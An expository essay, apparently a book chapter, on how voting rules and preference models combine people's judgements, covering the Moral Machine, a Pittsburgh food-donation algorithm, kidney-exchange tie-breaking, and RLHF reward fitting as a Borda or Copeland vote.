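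The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report to the federal transport minister, had already set out 20 rules for automated cars. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property, as most Moral Machine visitors did. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

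This conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the visitors' three strongest. Awad and colleagues reply that policymakers needn't give in to public opinion but should be ready to explain themselves and face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This is sensible political advice, but it doesn't show that the commission was wrong.

Noothigattu's team can accept Rule 9 fairly easily because they give the law priority over the vote. If a legislature adopted the rule, however, their model would lose most of its inputs. The 20 character counts would shrink to two, one for people and one for animals, because the other distinctions are based on personal features. The model would still include whether the victims were passengers and whether they were crossing legally. A designer could easily delete the forbidden weights, but she would be overruling the voters on some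 of the questions they had answered on the site.

Rule 8 goes further and says that nobody can program a real choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The Ethics Commission reasons that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that later looks at the circumstances may not find him culpable, and such judgments don't easily translate into general instructions written in advance. Awad and colleagues think people need to agree on instructions beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are. They have a point, because a car that simply brakes in its lane is also following an instruction, though that instruction doesn't require anyone to decide how much the life of a doctor or a homeless man is worth.

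*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the "utility" in a similar model fitted to Moral Machine answers measures only what individuals prefer. Utilitarians say that the right action maximises utility, but by utility they mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness. Maximising a score inferred from clicks is therefore not utilitarian ethics, even though the formula looks the same. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) adds that averages of moral judgments often reflect the majority or the status quo. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, and a model trained on their answers could reproduce that prejudice.

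### How a minority fares under averaging

Averaging can also give too little weight to a minority whose views are reasonable. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the simplest case, two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same views. Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about sparing pedestrians over passengers, and 30 per cent care only about sparing people who obey the law. Each group's weights on these two features can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The majority's arrow is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1), so they are 90 degrees apart.

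Only the direction of an arrow affects which outcome it favours. Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of cases in which two arrows disagree is then the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. These two groups therefore disagree in half of all cases.

The average arrow is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3), which lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's arrow. It therefore gives a different answer from the majority's in 23.2/180, or 12.9 per cent, of all cases, and the minority wins each of these. Since the groups disagree in 50 per cent of cases, the minority wins 12.9/50, or about 26 per cent, of the disputes, slightly less than its 30 per cent share of the population.

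The gap widens as the groups move further apart. Suppose the minority mainly wants to spare passengers, and cares about the law as well. Its arrow might be (−0.87, 0.5), which is 150 degrees from the majority's. Most of its weight now goes into cancelling part of the majority's preference for pedestrians. The average comes to about (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.8/150, or about 12.5 per cent, of disputes. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

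| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

So the minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. A separate majority vote on each case would be worse for the minority, because it would lose every dispute at any angle. In this model, averaging is a compromise between everyone's weights, but it gives the minority less than the 70–30 split suggests.

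All this assumes that people answer honestly. If they know how the system works, the majority can do better by exaggerating. In the 90-degree case, its members can pretend to prefer sparing people who break the law by reporting (0.90, −0.43). The average is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0), which points exactly in the direction the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable position, in which neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. For a 30 per cent minority, such a position exists as long as the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group can always gain by changing its answers.

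Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically because they were taking part in an opinion study, but voters who knew their answers would determine how real cars behaved might answer differently.

Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for averaging voters' weights. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean stops any individual from gaining by lying, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking a voter at random and using her weights also rewards honesty, and gives a 30 per cent minority its way 30 per cent of the time on average. But it leaves life-and-death decisions to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile people with opposed values, and suggest that voters may also need a way to argue with one another.

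### A proportional average

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that gives minorities a proportional say without a lottery. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances to the voters' arrows, while the paper's angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles. With two groups, the angular mean starts at the majority's arrow and turns towards the minority's by the minority's share of the angle between them. If the groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, a 30 per cent minority moves the result 45 degrees its way and wins 45/150, or 30 per cent, of disputes. Unlike picking a voter at random, this method also gives the same dilemma the same answer each time.

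Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group will agree with the resulting rankings on at least its population share of all comparisons, over the long run and with evenly spread cases. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts comparisons that nobody disputes. Groups 90 degrees apart already agree on half of all comparisons, so the 30 per cent minority would exceed its share even if it lost every dispute. Under the ordinary average, the minority agrees with 63 per cent of all decisions at 90 degrees. It falls below its 30 per cent share only at 150 degrees, where it agrees with 27 per cent.

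They also tested several rules on the weights of 137 Moral Machine voters, who were so alike that the minority problem hardly arose. The arrows representing their weights were 21 degrees apart on average and never more than 54. The ordinary and angular means differed by a few hundredths of a degree, and under every rule the worst-off voter agreed with the result in about 81 per cent of comparisons.

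When the researchers kept only the two features that divided the voters most, the average angle rose to 80 degrees, and some voters were direct opposites. Under the ordinary average, the worst-off voter now agreed with about 0.3 per cent of comparisons, less than half of the 1/137 (about 0.7 per cent) to which the proportional standard entitled her. The angular mean raised this to about 1.4 per cent, which meets the standard, though she would hardly notice the difference.

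Another rule, Proportional Sequential Borda, did far better, at about 22 per cent. It ranks options by putting the Borda winner first, then reducing the weight of the voters who helped it win before choosing the next option. This works well for long lists, but a car with two possible outcomes has only one comparison to make, so there is no later choice in which the losing voters would count for more.

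Proportional rules treat all views alike, including the prejudice against the Roma. If 70 per cent of voters held it and the other 30 per cent opposed it, the angular mean would still settle 70 per cent of their disputes in favour of the prejudiced voters. Rule 9 would protect the Roma better, because the car could not consider their ethnicity.

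## Stakeholder votes in food donation and kidney allocation

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged crashes they had never faced, and had no reason to think a car would act on their answers. Voter models should work better where voters know the subject and are affected by the result. The best-documented case is 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, it calls the charity, which chooses a recipient, such as a shelter or food pantry, and finds a volunteer to deliver it.

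A few dispatchers made these choices by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often chose for convenience, so a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more evenly, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so taking food to poorer ones could mean longer drives. No expert can say how many extra minutes of driving are justified to reach a needier pantry. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, therefore asked the people involved.

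### Who voted, and how the team modelled them

The 23 voters were three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All had volunteered to take part, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the pantries and shelters were supposed to represent the clients' interests.

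The voters compared recipients on eight factors, which the team had drawn from earlier interviews. The factors included travel time, the poverty rate among the recipient's clients and the number of weeks since its last donation. The team left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, sex or age.

Each voter first saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose one from each pair while thinking aloud. The team fitted a model to the answers much as the Moral Machine team had done. Voters could then write their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen voters answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model. In the last session, the 15 remaining voters saw graphs of both models and the cases where the two gave different results, then chose which should vote on their behalf. Ten chose the learned model and five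 chose their own rule.

The team tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people with results, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56 per cent of her answers, barely better than chance, while her own rule predicted 80 per cent. The director of one shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

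The two methods could also bring out different views in the same person. One staff member found that the comparisons made her think about daily operations, so her learned model weighted travel time heavily, while the rule she wrote favoured poor neighbourhoods. She chose the learned model because she thought it more practical, but her vote would have been different if the team had asked her only for a rule.

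### From 23 rankings to one list

When a donation comes in, every voter's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings.

All but one of the participants thought that some groups should count for more than others. The team averaged the weights they proposed and split each group's share equally among its members, as *WeBuildAI* describes:

| Group | Voters | Share of the vote | Share per voter |
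|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One staff member therefore counts as much as eight donors. This breaks May's condition of anonymity, but the voters wanted it because they thought the staff know the whole operation, while a donor's part ends when the food is handed over. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least weight. The weighting is hard to call unfair to the people who agreed to it, but the clients, who had the most at stake, had no part in setting the weights either.

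With 46 per cent of the vote, the staff have a lot of influence but can't decide alone. Suppose their models rank a shelter 10th and a pantry 30th on average, while everyone else's models rank the shelter 30th and the pantry 5th. The shelter's weighted average position is 0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 30 = 20.8, and the pantry's is 0.46 × 30 + 0.54 × 5 = 16.5, so the pantry ranks higher.

The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations, with their Borda scores and their average position in each group's rankings. The dispatcher makes the final choice, and almost all the participants were glad of this. One staff member pointed out that a computer will never know who loves peaches and makes peach pies.

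### What the vote changed

The team ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018, and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done:

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
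| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food went to more organisations and poorer areas without longer drives, so on these measures the charity didn't have to trade need against distance. But the simulation included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the types of food a recipient accepts. If dispatchers sometimes went back to the same pantry because others had turned the food down, the comparison overstates the voting system's advantage. It also doesn't show that the improvement came from voting. A formula that one thoughtful employee wrote with the same eight factors might have done just as well, but the only other benchmark was choosing recipients at random, which spread donations even more evenly.

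The case for voting therefore depends more on what participants thought of the process. They all said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and the charity. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still thought the algorithm was fair.

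These people had chosen to take part, and the researchers who interviewed them had built the system. One donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but most users of a larger system could not get to know the people behind it in this way. When the paper came out, the team had not yet studied the system in everyday use. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* lists work on bringing the method to more communities.

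### When the models get a voter wrong

The Moral Machine team merged its voters into one average model, after which the choice of voting rule hardly mattered. The food charity has few voters and can wait several seconds for an answer, so it can count a separate predicted ballot for each voter, and the rule matters again. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls this arrangement virtual democracy and examines which voting rules are likely to give the same result on the predicted ballots as on the ballots people would have cast. The paper puts the models' accuracy at about 90 per cent for each pair of recipients, so a predicted ranking of hundreds will contain many mistakes.

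With enough voters, one might expect these mistakes to cancel out, as they do in Condorcet's jury theorem. They don't always. Suppose 100 voters would rank five organisations as follows:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Shelter | Pantry | School | Clinic | Church |
| 45 | Pantry | School | Clinic | Church | Shelter |

The shelter beats every rival by 55 to 45, so it wins under the Copeland rule. Kahng and colleagues describe the errors that models make when predicting these rankings with the standard Mallows model, in which each pair that a predicted ranking gets wrong multiplies that ranking's probability by a constant factor. If the factor is a quarter, the models have a 20 per cent chance of reversing two organisations that a voter ranks next to each other, but only about a 1 per cent chance of reversing her first and last choices.

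The larger group ranks the shelter just above the pantry, so about 11 of the 55 models put them in the wrong order. The smaller group ranks them at opposite ends, and hardly any model makes that mistake. Nearly all the errors therefore favor the pantry, which now beats the shelter by about 55 to 45 and wins under the Copeland rule. Adding more voters would make this wrong result more certain.

Under the Borda count, the pantry wins by 345 points to 220 on the true ballots, and its expected lead on the predicted ballots is still about 107 points. Swapping two adjacent options on one ballot changes the difference between them by two under either method, which matters much more for a lead of 10 votes than for one of 125 points.

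Kahng's team prove general versions of both results. For any level of error and at least three options, they construct ballots with large majorities on which every rule in a broad family, including the Copeland and Kemeny rules, will probably give the wrong ranking. They also prove that, under the Borda count, if two options' true scores are far enough apart, the chance that the models reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes at low levels of error. At higher levels, it sometimes reversed pairs with close scores, but rarely pairs with scores far apart.

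This is a good practical reason to use the Borda count with voter models, but it won't persuade anyone who sides with Condorcet. In the example, the Borda count chooses the pantry over the majority's favourite even when the models are perfect.

The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. All the charity's models use the same eight factors, so if something else matters, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and only the dispatcher can correct them. The unequal weights also make errors cancel less well. Three models hold almost half the vote, so the 23 voters average out independent errors about as well as 12 equally weighted voters would.

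### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave people's judgements a much smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie. For example, if one patient can swap with either of two others, the algorithm has to leave one of the two without a kidney.

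The researchers first asked 100 online workers which characteristics should and should not affect a patient's priority. The workers most often said that age, health-related behaviour and general health should. The survey had given age as an example, which probably made them more likely to name it. Another 289 workers then compared eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each worker judged all 28 pairs. Workers chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94 per cent of the comparisons that included her, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6 per cent.

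The researchers pooled all the workers' answers and fitted one score to each type of patient, without a vote by the workers or by models of them. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose a patient with score p over one with score q in a fraction p/(p + q) of comparisons. So if 90 per cent of people choose the first patient, her score is nine times the second's.

The ratio reflects how many people prefer her, not how strongly, so it doesn't mean that saving her is worth nine times as much. If everyone slightly preferred to save a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 40-year-old, the ratio would be infinite. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two patient types, whose scores were 1 and 0.24. They had never asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another, so they didn't let the scores reduce the number of transplants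 and used them only to break ties between sets of swaps that help the same number of people.

Even then, the size of the scores could matter in principle. Suppose one set of swaps saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another saves two of the second type. Under the fitted scores, the first set wins by 1.003 to 0.47. If the eight types keep the same order but have evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993, the second set wins by 1.998 to 1.993. In simulations of five years of matching, however, each type of patient fared almost the same under either scoring.

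Breaking ties this way still had a large effect. The original algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type. The new one matched about the same share overall, but matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked one. Most of the patients who gained or lost were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Freedman's team did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They thought doctors, patients and donors should have a say in one, and voters should be able to ask experts about, for instance, the outlook for someone with skin cancer.

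### Whether people give the same answer twice

A voter model assumes that the voter has a fairly steady opinion to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking people the same questions about kidney patients. In the larger of their two studies, online participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order each time to make the repetition harder to notice. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who responded to at least half the questions.

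On three easy pairs, people made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time. On three pairs that divided the participants, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. In one of these pairs, an underweight patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while an obese patient would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years and had no dependants. Some participants always gave the same answers to the divisive pairs, while others chose each patient almost equally often. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

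People took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Changes were more common when a person's other answers suggested she saw the two patients as nearly equal. This makes the finding less worrying, because someone torn between two patients loses little if the model picks the wrong one.

A vote can also produce the same winner despite a fair amount of such wavering. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not measure the effect on a group's decision, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose each of 100 voters departs from her usual choice 14 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If their usual choices split 60 to 40, the larger side still wins outright about 97 times in 100. If they split 52 to 48, it wins outright only about 60 times in 100. Votes on divisive questions are the most likely to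 be close, so a designer should be wary of treating a narrow result as the voters' settled view.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two simple linear models of the same person from different days agreed on 83 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, against 78 per cent for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the daily models still agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Fitting a model to only 60 answers could therefore explain about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between models of the same person. Asking more questions would reduce that part, but not any disagreement caused by real changes in people's views from week to week. If views do change, somebody has to decide which week's view to count.

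Choosing the questions more cleverly may not help either. In active learning, a computer picks each new question based on earlier answers so that it can ask fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that how well this works depends on the assumptions behind the model and on how much people's answers vary.

Lee's team handled instability better, by letting people notice it and make up their minds. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he wrote his scoring rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter, and then answered new comparisons to see whether he could stick to that. This process takes hours of each person's time, and eight of the 23 volunteers dropped out before they could compare their models.

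### Why these questions suited a vote

The charity could list its donors, recipients, drivers and staff, and invite some of each to take part. A chatbot has far more users than anyone could interview, and its answers also affect people who never use it, such as the family of someone who takes an overdose. The charity was choosing among a few hundred organisations, and eight factors described them well enough for a model to learn from about 100 answers. The kidney study had eight types of patient. Nobody has a similar list of what makes one reply about painkillers better than another, let alone a list that also works for questions about tax or grief.

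In both projects, participants also answered a narrow question after somebody had settled the larger ones. The kidney researchers had already decided to save as many patients as possible. In Pittsburgh, distance was among the three most important factors in every group's average model, and all of these models favoured needier recipients, so people mainly disagreed about how to balance distance against need. Baharav and colleagues tried five ways of combining preferences on the food-donation data, and the voters were similar enough that all five gave each voter at least a proportional say. By contrast, the 100 users in the painkiller poll disagreed about whether the chatbot should answer the question at all.

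## The Borda count inside training from human feedback

The Pittsburgh method would not scale to chatbots. However, chatbot developers have for years combined people's preferences between answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rarely call this voting, but the standard formula for fitting a reward model contains a voting rule.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

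RLHF starts with annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. If an annotator ranks four answers instead, the developer splits the ranking into six comparisons. The developer pools all the annotators' comparisons and trains the reward model on them without identifying who made each choice.

Next, the developer fits the reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study, in which an answer with score p beats one with score q in a fraction p/(p + q) of comparisons. The reward r is the logarithm of an answer's score, so the predicted probability that someone prefers answer y to answer z is

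σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If it is zero, the model predicts an even split. A lead of 1 means that 73 per cent of people should prefer the first answer, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. To find the rewards that fit best, a computer minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)

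A comparison adds about 0.05 to this sum if the chosen answer is 3 ahead, and about 3.05 if it is 3 behind.

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards and penalizes it for drifting too far from the original model. If this training worked perfectly, the chance of each answer would be its original chance multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaled so that the chances add up to one. β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

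### Why the estimate is also a vote

Developers usually describe the fitting step as estimation and treat disagreement as random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that this can work, because the fitted rewards rank answers by average value if people's deviations from an answer's average value follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every answer.

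But annotators may also disagree because they want different things, as Carla and Dan do about their holiday. The fitting formula then determines whose preference wins, so it acts as a voting rule.

The rule turns out to be the Borda count. To see this cleanly, suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that every answer to a prompt can have any reward, whatever the other answers have. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and count an answer compared with itself as a tie, or ½. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y, z) when z is an answer drawn at random from those used in the comparisons. This is the average win rate of y, and when every answer is equally likely to be drawn, it gives the same order as Borda's points. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank the answers by this score:

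1. If r(y) rises slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to the average, over z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z).
2. At the best fit this change must be zero for every y, so the Borda score of y equals the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. For every answer, that average is the same function of its own reward, and the function always increases. A higher Borda score therefore goes with a higher reward, and the other way round.

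Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the results really came from a model of this kind. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in something close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan's team applied the link to RLHF.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank the painkiller answers A, B, C (full answer, caution and referral, refusal) and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average win rate against the other two answers, and so the highest reward:

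| Answer | Average win rate against the others | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B (caution and referral) | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C (refusal) | 0.2 | 0 |

These rewards match every answer's overall win rate but give the wrong prediction for all three pairs. They predict that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do. They also predict 78 per cent for A over C, where the true figure is 60, and 82 per cent for B over C, where it is 100. More data of the same kind would not remove the first error, though a developer who noticed it might blame noisy data.

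The gap between A and B is small, but training can widen it. If the chatbot originally gave the three answers equally often, with β = 1 it would give A 38 per cent of the time and B 51 per cent. With β = 10 it would give A 4 per cent of the time and B almost always.

### Compromise winners

The usual argument for a Borda winner is that nobody ranks it last, and this is true of B. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a consensus answer that no group strongly objects to, which a company serving everybody with one chatbot might well want. Many of the 60 might not have minded much if they had been told that their first choice would lose to their second.

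The usual criticism is that the Borda count favours blandness. Suppose annotators rank ten jokes written in response to a user's request. Half of them rank one joke first and the rest rank it last, while everybody ranks another joke second. The first joke has an average win rate of 50 per cent against the other candidates, and the second has 89 per cent. Favouring the second candidate seems sensible for medical advice, but a chatbot trained this way may often tell jokes that are nobody's favourite.

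Broad acceptability also differs from benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' rankings, which leaves out how much each annotator cares. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80 per cent of customers prefer the answer without the grants, its reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39, however much the other 20 per cent need the money.

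This is the same difficulty as with the calorie counts in recipes, and majority rule would do no better here. But Siththaranjan's team also warn that a system that gave extra weight to strong feelings could cater to extremists. They prove that comparisons alone cannot in general reveal which answer people value most on average.

Under the Borda count, annotators can also help their favorite answer by lying about their other preferences. In the painkiller example, supporters of the full answer can help it by claiming to prefer the refusal to the careful answer when comparing those two. If 21 of the 60 supporters do this, the careful answer's average win rate falls to 0.595 and the full answer comes out ahead. Paid annotators, like the Moral Machine's visitors, have little motive to do this.

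The "voters" in the training data can also be criteria rather than people. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on these and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. Combining the two kinds of comparison produced this balance without anyone at the company having to choose it.

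Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and to judge the answer by the bottom of that range. An answer that does well by one standard but terribly by the other then gets a low score. The better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher for 13 per cent of the prompts, and its accuracy in judging the helpfulness of ordinary answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This method nearly gives each standard a veto, which suits a conflict between helpfulness and harm better than it would suit jokes.

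### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, even if the aim is only to remove noise from the data. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the resulting data show A always beating B. An answer's average win rate is then the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins, so the fitted rewards rank the answers by the Copeland rule, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

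In the painkiller example, A now wins both its contests, B wins one and C none. The chatbot learns to prefer the full answer instead of the careful one, because of a step that many engineers would regard as housekeeping. (When one answer always beats another, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is infinite, so the developer has to add a penalty on large rewards. The order stays the same.)

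Anyone who sides with Condorcet may welcome this, but it treats a 51 to 49 vote the same as a unanimous one. It also needs several opinions on each pair, and developers often have only one because the model writes new answers for each annotator.

### Near-copies of an answer

An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the painkiller example, B's only advantage over A is that everybody prefers it to the refusal. If the answers in the comparisons are drawn at random, B gets the higher reward only when refusals make up more than a fifth of them. With one answer of each kind, refusals make up a third, so B gets the higher reward. But if the language model writes the full answer four times in slightly different words, and the careful answer and the refusal once each, refusals make up only a sixth. A then gets the higher reward, even though the annotators'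 preferences haven't changed.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this is likely to happen because a language model tends to produce a few basic answers over and over, with different phrasing or a different order of points. The number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the model's output, and has little to do with what people want.

Slightly worse copies can also help the original directly, as a bad paraphrase did in the objection to Maskin's argument for the Borda count. Suppose a user wants a eulogy for her uncle. Answer x is a funny speech, and u and v are the same speech with a few clumsier phrases. Answer y is a solemn speech, and w is a solemn poem. Half the annotators rank them x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Taking one annotator from each half, the Borda points are:

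| Answers on the ballot | x | u | v | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Without u and v | 2 | – | – | 3 | 1 |

The funny speech wins, but if somebody deletes its two inferior copies, the solemn speech wins. The two speeches are tied head to head, so the answers ranked just below them decide the result.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when a developer adds an answer very similar to an existing one, a better method should give the two nearly the same reward and hardly change all the other rewards. They prove that the standard method does not meet this requirement, and they fix the method by giving each answer a weight. They treat answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together, and the weight w(y) is the share of the space closer to y than to any other answer in the data.

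Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original falls to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the smaller the change in their joint weight.

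The repaired method multiplies the loss for each pair of answers by both their weights, so it minimises

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of answers and the second term, with a small positive λ, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The resulting rewards rank answers by a weighted average win rate. If the four versions of the full painkiller answer share a third of the weight between them, and the careful answer and the refusal have a third each, B wins again. In the eulogy example, if x, u and v share a third equally and y and w have a third each, y leads x by 0.67 to 0.61.

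Procaccia's team also tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, art came first. With the weighted method, the rewards barely changed. The researchers chose this case to show the problem and don't claim to know how often it arises in real training data.

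Their proof assumes that people feel similarly about answers that are close together in the space, so someone has to build a space where that is true. Two replies about painkillers may differ only in the position of a decimal point, and a method that measured similarity by wording would treat them as copies, even though one of them could kill the reader. Real data also contain fewer comparisons per answer than the theory requires, since most answers appear in only one. Procaccia's team suggest grouping similar answers first, which again requires deciding what counts as similar.

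### When the reward model overrules everybody

The Borda count, like all the standard voting rules, respects unanimity (Arrow's weak Pareto principle), but a real reward model can violate it.

The proof of the Borda result assumes that each answer's reward can be set independently. In practice, a reward model has to score answers no annotator has seen, so it computes the reward from an answer's features, and changing how it scores one answer changes how it scores others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the Bradley–Terry method can then give an answer a lower reward than one that everybody likes less, and so can any method in a broad family that penalises disagreement with annotators in a similar way.

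In a small version of their example, a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of her poem, and the possible replies vary in two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the annotators value both, but care three times as much about warmth as about detail. The other third want a short reply and don't care about warmth.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Fitted reward |
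|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Short review | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| One-liner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revised one-liner | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The revised one-liner is very slightly shorter and warmer than the original. All the annotators prefer it, some for its warmth and the others for its brevity. Yet the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for detail and 0.19 for warmth, which put it below the original. (The published proof has a slip in one voter's weights, and the example here avoids it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the mistake is correctable and the result stands.)

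To rank the revised one-liner above the other one, the model would have to weight warmth more than twice as heavily as detail. That would fit the other five pairs of replies worse, and those pairs affect the total loss far more because their replies are much further apart. Ranking the two one-liners in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

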